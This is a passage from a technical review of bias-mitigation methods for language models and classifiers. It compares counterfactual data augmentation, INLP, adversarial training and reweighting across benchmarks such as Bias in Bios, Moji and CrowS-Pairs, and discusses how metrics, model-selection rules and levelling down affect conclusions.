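$$L=t_1-\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(z_j\mid h_j),\qquad \text{compression}=\frac{n}{L}.$$

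For example, 1,000 people might be split into batches of 100, 300 and 600. If the probe gives the true gender a probability of 0.8 in the second batch and 0.95 in the third, the batches take 100, 97 and 44 bits to send, and the compression is 1,000/241, or 4.1. If the probability is only 0.6 in the second batch and still 0.95 in the third, the total is 365 bits and the compression is 2.7. The final probe is equally good in both cases, but it needed more examples in the second case. In Voita and Titov's test, the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173, even though the probe was more accurate on the random labels.

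Zakizadeh and Pilehvar applied this measure to the last layer of two sizes of BERT, using the biographies. A higher value means that gender is easier to extract. Their paper prints the ratio inverted, so a value of 23, read literally, would mean that the probe needs 23 times as many bits as guessing does. The last column is one divided by the compression.

| Model | Debiasing | Compression of gender | Bits per person |
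|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| BERT-large | CDA from the start of pre-training | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| BERT-large | CDA added afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 |
| BERT-base | None | 23.47 | 0.043 |
| BERT-base | Dropout added afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 |

Using CDA from the start roughly halved the compression, while adding it later reduced compression by only 12%. Adding dropout later made gender slightly easier to extract, though a change of 5% may be noise. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that debiasing has to happen during pre-training. But even the best result in the table is far from removing gender information. At 0.083 bits per person, the probe typically assigns the true gender a probability of 94%, compared with 97% for the original model.

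Timing also mattered much less for BERT-large's predictions. CDA raised a gender-neutrality score, for which 100 is ideal, from 58.7 to 84.3 when used from the start and to 84.6 when added later. On a StereoSet score that rewards both low stereotyping and good language modelling, the two versions reached 70.6 and 69.1, up from 64.0. The early version was clearly better only on CrowS-Pairs, with 53.8 against 56.9. A developer who wants less stereotyped word predictions might therefore gain little by retraining from scratch.

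Fine-tuning may shrink the difference further. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the original encoders to predict occupations, the compression of gender fell sharply, often below that of the same network trained from random weights. They did not fine-tune the debiased encoders in this way, so their results don't show whether early CDA keeps its advantage.

Few teams test debiasing from the start of pre-training because pre-training BERT once takes more than 500 GPU-hours. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) looked for a substitute that needs less compute among *BabyLMs*, small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The model they chose takes about 30 GPU-hours to pre-train.

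One study began with finished models, including BERT, and averaged CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet into one bias score. SentenceDebias lowered this score in every model. INLP lowered it when aimed at gender but not when aimed at race, and aiming it at race also made the models less able. Among the methods that retrain the model, CDA worked better for gender than for race, and dropout had a weaker effect. A loss designed to neutralise stereotypes caused the largest drops in both bias and ability. Some of the drop in bias may be a side effect of the drop in ability, because more able models tend to be more biased. The correlation between ability and bias was 0.75 across 16 standard models and 0.83 across nine BabyLMs.

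Changes in the small model's bias and ability correlated with BERT's at 0.98. This figure overstates the agreement, because it is calculated using the weighting of bias and ability that makes the two models agree best, and the comparison covers only a handful of methods. The agreement was still good enough for Trhlik and colleagues to use the small model for experiments that would take too much compute with BERT.

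One experiment applied counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) to the whole training corpus, which made it 59% larger. Bias stopped growing early in training, while ability lagged at first and then nearly caught up. The experiment also included a control model, trained on a corpus enlarged by the same number of random duplicates. The control lost as much ability as the CDA model but little bias, so the swapped words, not the extra text, account for most of the reduction in bias. Meade and colleagues' survey had no such control.

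In another experiment, deleting the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, reduced bias much more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences. Rewriting the toxic sentences with Llama 3.3 had surprisingly little effect, possibly because the rewritten text carried Llama's own biases.

These results support early intervention, but they don't measure how much it adds. Trhlik and colleagues used different text for CDA on finished models than for CDA from the start of training, and they measured bias only in the language model, not in any task.

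### How strongly to debias

Debiasing becomes stronger as INLP removes more directions, or as the experimenter raises $\lambda$, the weight of the extra term in adversarial training and the equal-opportunity losses. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues treat these settings as equivalent controls on debiasing strength. Setting either to zero leaves the ordinary classifier, and raising it usually increases fairness and reduces accuracy. Resampling is adjustable too, since an experimenter can choose any mixture of the original data and fully balanced data.

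Some methods need more computation than others to vary the strength of debiasing. A single run of INLP produces every weaker setting on the way to a stronger one, but each new value of $\lambda$ normally requires training another network. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) avoids this retraining by using a single network whose user chooses the balance between fairness and accuracy after training. In its tests on toxic comments, each competing method needed 20 models to draw the same curve. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) instead trains the classifier towards a balance chosen in advance.

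Plotting accuracy against fairness for every setting gives a trade-off curve. The table lists points from two such curves that Han and colleagues measured on Bias in Bios, using four groups that combine gender and economic status. The ordinary classifier scored about 82% on accuracy and about 58% on fairness.

| INLP, accuracy | INLP, fairness | Adversarial, accuracy | Adversarial, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
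| 81.4% | 62.4% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| – | – | 79.1% | 64.5% |
| – | – | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| 53.8% | 75.0% | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| – | – | 64.6% | 83.7% |
| 29.8% | 100.0% | 51.6% | 90.2% |

At full accuracy, INLP's fairness score is about 3 points higher than adversarial training's. With stronger debiasing, adversarial training wins easily. At 64.6% accuracy and 83.7% fairness, it beats INLP's middle point on both measures. The method a paper recommends could therefore depend on whether it compared only gentle settings or only strong ones.

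The last INLP point has perfect fairness and an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up 29.9% of the training set, so the classifier probably predicts "professor" for everyone. It would classify every professor correctly and everyone else incorrectly, regardless of group, so every gap between groups would be zero. A useful classifier could get the same equal opportunity score, so the score means little without the accuracy.

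### Which layer, and which space

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that gender becomes harder to extract through most of an encoder's layers, then much easier near the end, and is easiest to extract from the last layer. That suggests editing the last layer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which adjusts individual neurons in language models, also supports this choice. For most neurons in the first layer, the signal used to trace bias was more than a hundred times weaker than in the last, and changing the lower layers gave worse debiasing on StereoSet.

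*Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) locates the bias earlier by comparing the words a model favours at each layer when the prompt contains a biasing context. The divergence peaked between layers 12 and 15 in Qwen 2.5 7B and between layers 15 and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, then levelled off. Editing the hidden layers made the models' text collapse, so the method changes the final word scores instead.

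These findings are compatible because the layer where a probe most easily detects gender may differ from the layer where a prompt shifts the answer. FairSteer and affine editing both work on hidden layers with limited side effects, so the collapse does not rule out hidden-layer edits in general. Plain ablation broke Gemma 3 but affine editing did not, which suggests that the kind of edit matters at least as much as the layer.

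The number of layers edited also affects how strong the edit is. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies the same projection to a model's last five layers at once to make the edit stronger.

Another option is to transform the vectors before editing them. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*. The model's sentence vectors cluster by language even when the sentences mean the same thing, so a gender direction learned from English may fit Dutch badly. To bring the languages together, the researchers trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it.

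Their training data came from 152,938 sentences of TED talks, each in English, French, German and Dutch. One shared encoder compresses the vector of a sentence in any of these languages to 128 numbers, and each language has its own decoder. For a sentence $x$ and its translation $y$, the loss adds up four reconstruction errors:

$$L=L(x\to x)+L(y\to y)+L(x\to y)+L(y\to x).$$

The last two terms force the compressed vector of an English sentence to contain what the Dutch decoder needs, which pushes translations towards the same point. Peng and colleagues then ran INLP or SentenceDebias on the compressed vectors and decoded the result. For the results in the table, they used only English text to find the directions to remove. The table shows how far the model's CrowS-Pairs score was from the ideal of 50, averaged over gender, race and religion.

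| Test language | No debiasing | INLP, original space | INLP, shared space | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 13.61 | 7.50 | 11.39 | 10.00 |
| French | 16.94 | 15.28 | 10.56 | 16.11 | 9.44 |
| German | 11.39 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 11.67 | 6.94 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.67 | 5.83 | 16.11 | 7.78 |

In the original space, English INLP did not help Dutch and made German slightly worse, but in the shared space it reduced the Dutch figure by almost two thirds. A better-aligned space therefore seems to help more than switching between INLP and SentenceDebias.

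The table has no column for vectors that went through the autoencoder without any debiasing, which weakens that conclusion. Compressing a vector into 128 numbers loses information, and that loss alone can move a score towards 50. INLP's large gain in English, where translation isn't an issue, makes this explanation more plausible. Peng and colleagues found changes of at most 1.3 points on three GLUE tasks, which suggests that compression does little harm to classification, but those tasks don't test the word probabilities that CrowS-Pairs depends on.

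The test sets are also small. Each sample has 40 sentence pairs, so one pair changes a score by 2.5 points. Even an unbiased model would deviate by about 4 to 6 points by chance, depending on how the samples are averaged, so the Dutch result of 5.83 is within the range expected from an unbiased model. Where the original bias was too small to be statistically significant, debiasing sometimes overcorrected and increased it.

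### Word lists, labels and languages

Many methods depend on a handwritten list of words. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) derived a gender direction from first names and compared it with the usual one, derived from pairs such as "he" and "she". The dot product of the two directions was 0.809, which corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees. Removing one direction would leave 59% of the other's length.

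Word lists also affect the measurements. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a replication study, confirmed that bias scores vary greatly between the lists that different papers use for the same category. *OSCaR* (2020) warns that INLP and Hard Debias need long lists to work well, and that these lists often overlap with the words in the bias tests, so the methods may look better than they would on words outside the lists.

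*Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) found that longer word lists improved the debiasing of word embeddings but had less clear effects on encoders. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) varied the word list, the texts in which the words appeared and the filtering of outliers, and got significantly different results.

Hard Debias also needs a list of words, such as "king", that should keep their gender. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) attributes some of the method's poor results to mistakes in that list, not to the projection. The paper's alternative method compares two directions, one from pairs that differ in gender by definition, such as "man" and "woman", and one from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife". It edits a word only if the word is more strongly associated with the stereotyped direction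 than with the definitional one.

A word list made for English may not translate fully into another language. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, adapted four methods to Maltese, a Semitic language with many Romance words and extensive grammatical gender. They translated an English list of gendered words and corrected it by hand. They lost some pairs because "gal" and "chick" translate to the same Maltese word, and others because Maltese had no equivalent, which left 193.

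Swapping those words was harder than translating them. In Maltese, "he works" is *hu jaħdem* and "she works" is *hi taħdem*, so a program that changes only the pronoun gets the verb wrong. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors of this kind. The training data had over 400,000 sentences, too many for anyone to correct every error.

Galea and Borg compared English BERT with BERTu, a version trained only on Maltese. GuiDebias is a fine-tuning method designed to reduce gender bias while preserving language ability. For BERTu, the table shows the GuiDebias result with the hand-checked Maltese data.

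| Method | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, SEAT | BERTu, CrowS-Pairs | BERTu, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.50 | 0.620 | 55.40 | 0.530 |
| CDA | 55.60 | 0.752 | 49.19 | 0.460 |
| Dropout | 57.15 | 0.538 | 53.92 | 0.737 |
| GuiDebias | 53.08 | 0.543 | 55.46 | 0.529 |
| Auto-Debias | 54.05 | 0.772 | 52.78 | 0.495 |

GuiDebias had the best overall results in English and no effect in Maltese. It raised BERTu's CrowS-Pairs score to 57.84 when used with machine-translated data, in which some words were still in English. CDA worked best in Maltese despite its broken sentences. Dropout lowered the SEAT score in English and raised it in Maltese.

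CDA's win should be treated with some caution. Galea and Borg write that it lowered both scores in both languages, but their figures show BERT's SEAT score rising. They also had no good test of how the ungrammatical sentences affected BERTu's Maltese, and a model that has become less accurate with grammatical gender might well score as less biased. CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, while the training targeted only gender.

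Classifiers use labels in place of word lists, and the choice of labels can matter just as much. When Shen and colleagues grouped the biographies by gender alone, the ordinary classifier had a fairness score of about 85%. With Han and colleagues' four groups, it had about 58%. Part of this drop occurs because the score adds up each group's distance from the average, and four groups contribute more distances than two. Small groups also make the score noisier. The training set has 221 rappers with both labels, of whom about two are women from less wealthy countries, so the test set should contain about one. With only one person in that group, its true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%.

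### How to pick the final model

A debiasing method produces a whole curve of classifiers, and a paper usually reports one. Researchers often pick the one with the smallest *distance to the optimum* (DTO), where the optimum is an imaginary classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect fairness. With both scores in per cent,

$$\mathrm{DTO}=\sqrt{(100-\text{accuracy})^2+(100-\text{fairness})^2}.$$

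In the *fairlib* experiments of Shen and colleagues, INLP had an accuracy of 73.3% and a fairness score of 85.6% on Moji. It therefore falls short by 26.7 and 14.4 points, and its distance is

$$\sqrt{26.7^2+14.4^2}=30.3.$$

The other seven debiasing methods had distances between 26.3 and 27.5. They all beat INLP on both accuracy and fairness, so INLP would come last on Moji however the two scores were weighted.

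On Bias in Bios, the ranking of INLP and adversarial training depends on the weights given to accuracy and fairness. INLP had 82.30% accuracy and 88.62% fairness, while adversarial training had 81.66% and 90.74%. Choosing between them means deciding whether 2.1 points of fairness are worth 0.6 points of accuracy. The usual formula weights the two equally. Multiplying the squared accuracy term by a weight $w$ gives the following distances.

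| Weight $w$ on accuracy | INLP | Adversarial training | Closer to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.04 | 20.54 | Adversarial training |
| 2 | 27.50 | 27.54 | INLP |
| 3 | 32.70 | 33.09 | INLP |

The order changes at a weight of about 1.9. A company that loses money on every misclassified CV could easily defend a weight of 2, and a regulator could as easily defend one below 1.

Moving the optimum can also change which method ranks first. No classifier reaches 100% accuracy on the biographies, so some researchers set the optimum at the best accuracy that any method achieved, here 83.83%. With the optimum at 100%, INLP is closer to it than EO-CLA, the class-wise equal-opportunity loss, with a distance of 21.04 against 21.35. With the optimum at 83.83%, EO-CLA is closer, at 11.32 against 11.48. Han and colleagues prove more generally that, of two classifiers equally far from the lower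 optimum, the more accurate one is closer to the higher optimum.

Other papers pick the most accurate classifier, or the fairest one that loses no more than a set amount of accuracy. Han and colleagues applied several such rules to the same four methods on the four-group biographies, using development data to choose each classifier. The table gives the distance to the optimum on the test data, where lower is better. In the last column, the adversary also receives the true occupation.

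| Rule for picking the classifier | INLP | Adversarial | Diverse adversaries | Adversary with task label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness within 10 points of ordinary accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method ranks first under one rule. Researchers who propose a new method could therefore choose a rule that puts it first without changing any classifier, and they might do so without noticing.

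Han and colleagues propose comparing the area under the whole trade-off curve, which requires no choice of classifier. By that measure, the diverse adversaries come first with 44.5 and INLP last with 39.8. But the area also includes settings that nobody would use, such as a classifier that labels everyone a professor. Han and colleagues suggest restricting it to an acceptable range of accuracy or fairness, which brings back some of the choice that the area was meant to avoid. I expect most users know the lowest accuracy they can accept, and comparing methods at that level would be more useful to them than averaging over the curve.

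Even with the rule fixed, tuning effort affects the result. When Shen and colleagues reimplemented INLP, FairBatch and two kinds of adversarial training for *fairlib*, all four did better than in their original papers, which they attribute to better tuning and model selection. INLP's result at a given number of rounds also depended heavily on the random seed, so they reported a single run. If a new method beats the published figures for an old one, the reason may only be that it was tuned more carefully.

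## Why a method must be tested on several tasks

Several rankings in the earlier sections changed with the benchmark. INLP beat CDA on SEAT for gender in BERT but not for race in GPT-2, and prompting's lead over training was much larger on BBQ than on FairMT-Bench. It is hard to tell from such comparisons whether the task, the data or the measure caused the difference.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues separated some of these causes. They ran eight debiasing methods on three tasks using the same software. For two of the tasks, they also changed the training data step by step while keeping the test data the same.

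The tasks were to predict mood on Moji (two classes), occupation on Bias in Bios (28 classes), and *valence*, a score for how positive a Facebook post is. The methods were downsampling, reweighting, adversarial training with one adversary or several diverse ones, FairBatch, the two equal-opportunity losses (EO-CLA and EO-GLB) and INLP. All worked on top of frozen encoders.

### From stereotyped to reversed training data

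One number, $\alpha$, controls how stereotyped the training data are. For each occupation $y$, the share of women becomes

$$P'(\text{woman}\mid y)=(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{woman}\mid y)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Nurses who are women | Surgeons who are women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original data) | 90% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 32% |
| 1 (balanced) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 (reversed) | 10% | 85% |

At $\alpha=2$, the classifier is trained on data in which most nurses are men, then tested on data in which 90% of nurses are women. A method that works only when the training data are skewed in one direction will do badly at some values of $\alpha$.

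This version does not change the size of each occupation. A second version also moves the occupations towards equal size, so that at $\alpha=1$ each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender has the same share. Above $\alpha=1$, the formula can give large groups a negative share, which Han and colleagues replace with zero before rescaling the rest. Male professors, who are 16% of the original training set, are removed entirely at an $\alpha$ of about 1.12, and female professors at about 1.15. Professors still make up about 30% of the test set, so once both groups are gone, accuracy cannot exceed about 70% with any debiasing method. The large drops in accuracy that Han and colleagues report above $\alpha=1$ are therefore little evidence about debiasing.

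### Different winners on three tasks

On the usual version of Moji, reweighting has a distance to the optimum of 27.7, which is larger than that of every other method except INLP (32.3). The other six methods are between 26.3 and 27.4. But when 90% of the training tweets are happy, reweighting and EO-GLB have the best accuracy and the smallest distances at every level of stereotyping. A team that tested only on the usual version would have had no reason to choose reweighting.

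One of the training sets in that experiment shows why the order changes.

| Combination | Share of training set | Share after downsampling | Share of total weight after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 18% | 45% | 25% |
| Happy, SAE | 72% | 45% | 25% |
| Sad, AAE | 8% | 5% | 25% |
| Sad, SAE | 2% | 5% | 25% |

Half of the test tweets are sad, so a classifier that learned to predict "happy" in unclear cases will make many mistakes. Downsampling balances the dialects within each mood but keeps nine happy tweets for every sad one. FairBatch and EO-CLA also compare dialects only within a mood. Reweighting corrects both the dialect and the mood imbalance. EO-GLB does something similar by giving more weight to the rarer sad tweets.

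Adversarial training has a different problem here. In this training set, 74% of the tweets are in SAE, so an adversary can do fairly well by always predicting SAE, and the encoder then learns little from training against it. Han and colleagues add that an adversary that ignores the task label cannot optimize for equal opportunity. That can't be the whole explanation, since the diverse adversaries have the smallest distance on the standard version of Moji.

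On Bias in Bios, the adversarial methods did best when only the stereotyping varied. An adversary distinguishes two genders however many occupations there are, while the equal-opportunity losses require an estimate of the average loss for each of 56 groups. With the original mix of occupations, a batch of 1,024 biographies contains about 306 professors but fewer than four rappers, so some of those estimates are mostly noise. EO-GLB did worse than EO-CLA here because it also tries to even out the occupations, which does not help when the training and test sets have the same mix. When the sizes of the occupations varied as well, EO-GLB did better than EO-CLA.

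For the third task, two annotators had rated 2,883 Facebook posts from 1 to 9, and the model had to predict their average rating. Han and colleagues measured performance as the correlation between predicted and true ratings, and fairness as one minus the difference between the correlations for men's and women's posts. Both are expressed as percentages.

| Method | Correlation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
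| None | 63.38 | 85.18 |
| Reweighting | 63.69 | 84.73 |
| EO-GLB | 65.37 | 85.03 |
| EO-CLA | 65.88 | 85.05 |
| FairBatch | 68.25 | 85.18 |
| Diverse adversaries | 69.02 | 85.66 |
| Adversarial training | 69.41 | 85.81 |
| INLP | 70.46 | 88.54 |

INLP, the weakest method on Moji, is the best here on both measures, and reweighting has almost no effect. Han and colleagues suspect that the deeper methods overfit. This is plausible because the first added layer alone has 768 × 200 = 153,600 weights, while each round of training used at most about 2,300 posts. A linear method is much less able to memorise so few examples.

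The gain of seven points in correlation may therefore have little to do with gender. A simple linear predictor without erasure might have done as well, but the experiment did not include one. INLP's fairness result also held only partly when the task was to predict arousal, meaning how excited the writer sounds, from the same posts. INLP had a larger difference in correlation between men and women than the untreated model (0.09 against 0.06), though it had the smallest difference in average error. Downsampling had a correlation of zero on arousal because it cuts every group to the size of the smallest.

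FairBatch failed more abruptly, stopping with an error at $\alpha=1.75$ and $\alpha=2$ on the version of the biographies that also changes the sizes of the occupations. FairBatch needs an error rate for every group, which it cannot compute when a batch contains no members of that group. At $\alpha=1.75$, the formula removes all the female nurses but keeps the male ones. Even a group that makes up 0.1% of the training set would be missing from over a third of random batches of 1,024. Tests on the standard version of Moji would not reveal this problem, because its smallest group has 10,000 tweets.

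### Measures that disagree on the same task

The choice of measure can change the result even when the task stays the same. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether lower bias on an intrinsic measure makes applications fairer. The measure was WEAT, the word-level test from which SEAT derives. Their experiments had four steps:

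1. Train word vectors with one of two common algorithms, word2vec or fastText.
2. Make the vectors more or less biased, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the finished vectors of stereotyped word pairs closer together or further apart.
3. Measure bias with WEAT.
4. Train a system for coreference or hate speech detection on the frozen vectors and measure how its precision and recall differ between groups.

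Across hundreds of models, no correlation between WEAT and the task measures held in every condition. The closest match was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec. One would most expect a match there, because WEAT and the coreference test both use career words. With fastText, the same task gave no significant correlation. For hate speech in Spanish, the researchers found no positive correlation for gender or migrants, except in one narrow case that they attributed to noise.

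The two extrinsic measures didn't agree either. Before any debiasing, the English hate speech detector built on fastText had 10 points higher precision for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women. With word2vec, precision was 4 points lower for abuse aimed at men. Precision alone would have suggested that the choice of word vectors reverses the bias, but recall was 6 points lower for abuse aimed at men with both kinds of vectors.

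Part of the mismatch comes from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT words taken from the task's own test data. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech. Even for coreference, F1 still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences when the WEAT score was zero. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation depended on the choice of data. A strong correlation disappeared ($r^2=0.025$) when the intrinsic and extrinsic measures used different datasets.

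Newer models still have this problem. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight chat models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then to score candidates who differed only in surname for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points out of 100 for high status than it gave common ones, yet surnames barely affected its decisions. Across the models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the individual cases are better evidence than the correlation.

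Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They fine-tuned three chat models on questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with a loss that penalises the squared difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then fine-tuned the models on three decision tasks without further debiasing, and 23 of 27 fairness scores improved. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much still depends on the task (lower scores are fairer).

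| Task | Demographic parity gap, before | After | Equalised odds gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting employment | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.275 | 0.265 |
| Predicting income | 0.308 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| Judging credit risk | 0.050 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.240 |

On the credit task, both gaps roughly doubled. The credit dataset is the smallest of the three, so chance may explain some of the increase. But a lender that relied on the first two rows could have adopted a method that made its decisions less fair.

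### Statistical and causal fairness

There are also two ways to ask whether a classifier treats women and men equally. *Statistical fairness* compares its predictions on real texts about women with those on real texts about men. *Causal fairness* takes the same text, changes the gendered words and checks whether the prediction changes. For a yes-or-no prediction, the two gaps are

$$P(\hat y=1\mid \text{female})-P(\hat y=1\mid \text{male})\quad\text{and}\quad P(\hat y=1\mid do(\text{female}))-P(\hat y=1\mid do(\text{male})),$$

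where $do(\text{female})$ means that the experimenter has given every text female words. Demographic parity and the TPR gap are statistical measures.

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) applied both kinds of measure to a BERT classifier for toxic comments. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the classifier labels comments "toxic" more often when they are about women.

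| Training | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | 0.89 |
| CDA | −3.02 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting | −1.44 | 1.44 |
| Undersampling | −1.54 | 1.67 |
| Undersampling and CDA | −1.90 | 0.11 |

Reweighting and undersampling narrowed the statistical gap but widened the causal one. CDA narrowed the causal gap and widened the statistical one, although the widening is within the variation between runs. The ordinary classifier appears biased against one gender on the statistical measure and against the other on the causal measure.

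The opposite signs suggest an explanation, which Chen and colleagues do not test. The statistical gap may be roughly the sum of two effects, one from the gendered words and one from everything else in the comments. If so, the words contribute 0.89 and the rest −3.68 for the ordinary classifier, compared with 1.44 and −2.88 after reweighting. About 40% of the improvement in the statistical gap would then come from a stronger reaction to female words, which offsets the other differences. Reweighting brings the groups' totals closer, but it also makes the classifier more likely to judge two comments differently when they are identical except that one says "she".

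A simpler experiment shows why causal fairness does not guarantee statistical fairness. The researchers trained a word-list classifier on Bias in Bios and set its weights for explicitly gendered words to zero. This made the causal gap exactly zero for every occupation, but most occupations still had a statistical gap because the text contained other clues to gender. CDA almost eliminated the causal gap in BERT too, but did not change the statistical gap much.

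On the biographies, however, reweighting and undersampling reduced both gaps, so the conflict in the table does not occur on every task. Combining resampling with CDA was a good compromise on both tasks. It reduced the statistical TPR gap on the biographies by 11% to 16% compared with resampling alone. Undersampling, with or without CDA, lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points.

### Harm that averages hide

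An average score, such as the GLUE averages that Meade and colleagues reported, can hide losses on the items that mention gender. If a tenth of the items mention women and accuracy on them falls by 5 points, the average falls by only half a point.

Kaneko and colleagues looked for such losses in nine GLUE tasks. Of the 872 film-review sentences in one task, 187 contained female words and 75 mentioned occupations. Of the 40,430 question pairs in another, 3,331 mentioned occupations. The table shows how much BERT's scores changed after debiasing with CDA.

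| Task | All items | Items with female words |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | −1.36 | −3.42 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | −1.01 | −1.95 |
| Recognising duplicate questions | −0.21 | −0.69 |
| Classifying film reviews | −0.11 | −0.81 |

With heavier dropout, the grammar score rose by 0.42 points overall but fell by 0.14 on items with female words. In another experiment, as the researchers swapped gendered words in more of the training data, losses on the gendered items grew in the three largest tasks, while the overall figure rose and fell in two of them.

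These figures should be treated with some caution, because a change of 0.81 points on 187 sentences is only one or two sentences. The word counts also look odd, since 98% of the items in one task supposedly contain a male word. A program that counted the "he" in "the" would produce a figure like that. If it also counted the "her" in "there" as a female word, the table would understate the damage to sentences that are actually about women.

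An average gap between groups can hide a different kind of harm. In the invented example from the first section, a classifier recognised 12 of 20 female surgeons and 40 of 50 male ones. Suppose a debiased version recognises 11 of the women and 28 of the men. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 1, even though the classifier does slightly worse on women and much worse on men. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this *levelling down*.

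*Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) found it in Bias in Bios. They tested CDA, INLP, a method that enforces equal opportunity, and "decoupled" classifiers, which handle each gender separately. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | TPR, women | TPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89 | 15.65 | 80.58 | 78.70 |
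| Equal opportunity | 72.81 | 11.98 | 73.35 | 71.41 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 79.87 | 15.61 | 80.57 | 78.67 |
| CDA | 79.79 | 14.15 | 80.56 | 78.51 |
| INLP | 78.14 | 12.11 | 78.90 | 76.77 |

Every method narrowed the gap, but none raised the true positive rate of either gender. The decoupled classifiers and CDA lowered the rates by too little to matter, while the equal-opportunity method lowered both by about 7 points.

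Women originally had the higher overall rate, so the totals can't show whether the disadvantaged group did worse in a particular occupation. Zhu and colleagues therefore also checked, for each occupation, whether the gap had narrowed without a drop in the true positive rate of the group that was originally worse off. No method passed this test in more than half of the occupations. INLP lowered women's true positive rate in about half of them. The gap widened in 4 of the 28 occupations with INLP and in 11 with each of the other methods.

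Debiasing does not always cause levelling down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compared bias mitigation methods across many tasks and found that the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, depending on the method. The advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 25% to 63% of tasks. Debiasing is also more likely to cause losses on Bias in Bios than on Moji, where it usually raises accuracy.

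### What a sound comparison needs

A paper that recommends a method for general use should test it on several types of task, including binary classification, multiclass classification, regression and, for chat models, free-text generation. Raj and colleagues come closer to this than most. They tested their method on sentence preference, question answering, coreference and open-ended writing, and checked for side effects on reasoning tests. But their tests consist mostly of short, artificial sentences and questions, and none involves classifying real documents about people, as Bias in Bios does.

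Each classification task needs several versions of the training data. It is worth varying the stereotyping and the class sizes separately, because reweighting's advantage on Moji appeared only when the classes were unequal. The results should include an intrinsic measure and extrinsic measures of both statistical and causal fairness. Reporting each group's score before and after debiasing, along with results on the items that mention the group, would reveal the two kinds of hidden harm.

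Equal tuning is harder to arrange. Han and colleagues tried 60 values of the main setting for adversarial training and another 60 for the diverse adversaries' extra penalty. They tried 40 each for FairBatch and the equal-opportunity losses, and none for reweighting, which has no setting to tune in its standard form. But overcorrection roughly halved reweighting's TPR gap in the earlier experiment on Moji, so reweighting could have benefited from tuning too. Giving every method the same number of trials would be fairer, though it would still favour slow methods, which use more computing time per trial.

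The methods being compared should also match in how strongly they debias, since a gentle method usually does less damage than a drastic one. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024), for example, allowed a difference of at most 0.005 between bias scores.

Repeated runs show which differences are worth explaining. On the standard version of Moji, EO-CLA had a fairness score of 90.7 and adversarial training had 90.4, but adversarial training's score varied by 1.75 points between runs, so the order of the two methods isn't meaningful. On the Facebook posts, reweighting improved the correlation by 0.3 points, while the untreated model's correlation varied by 2.5.

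Testing eight methods at nine values of $\alpha$, with 40 trials for each combination, would require training 2,880 classifiers for one dataset, before any repeats. That is feasible with two small layers on a frozen encoder but not with a large chat model. Researchers who work on chat models will have to choose a few informative conditions, such as the original, balanced and reversed data.

### The case for testing only one's own task

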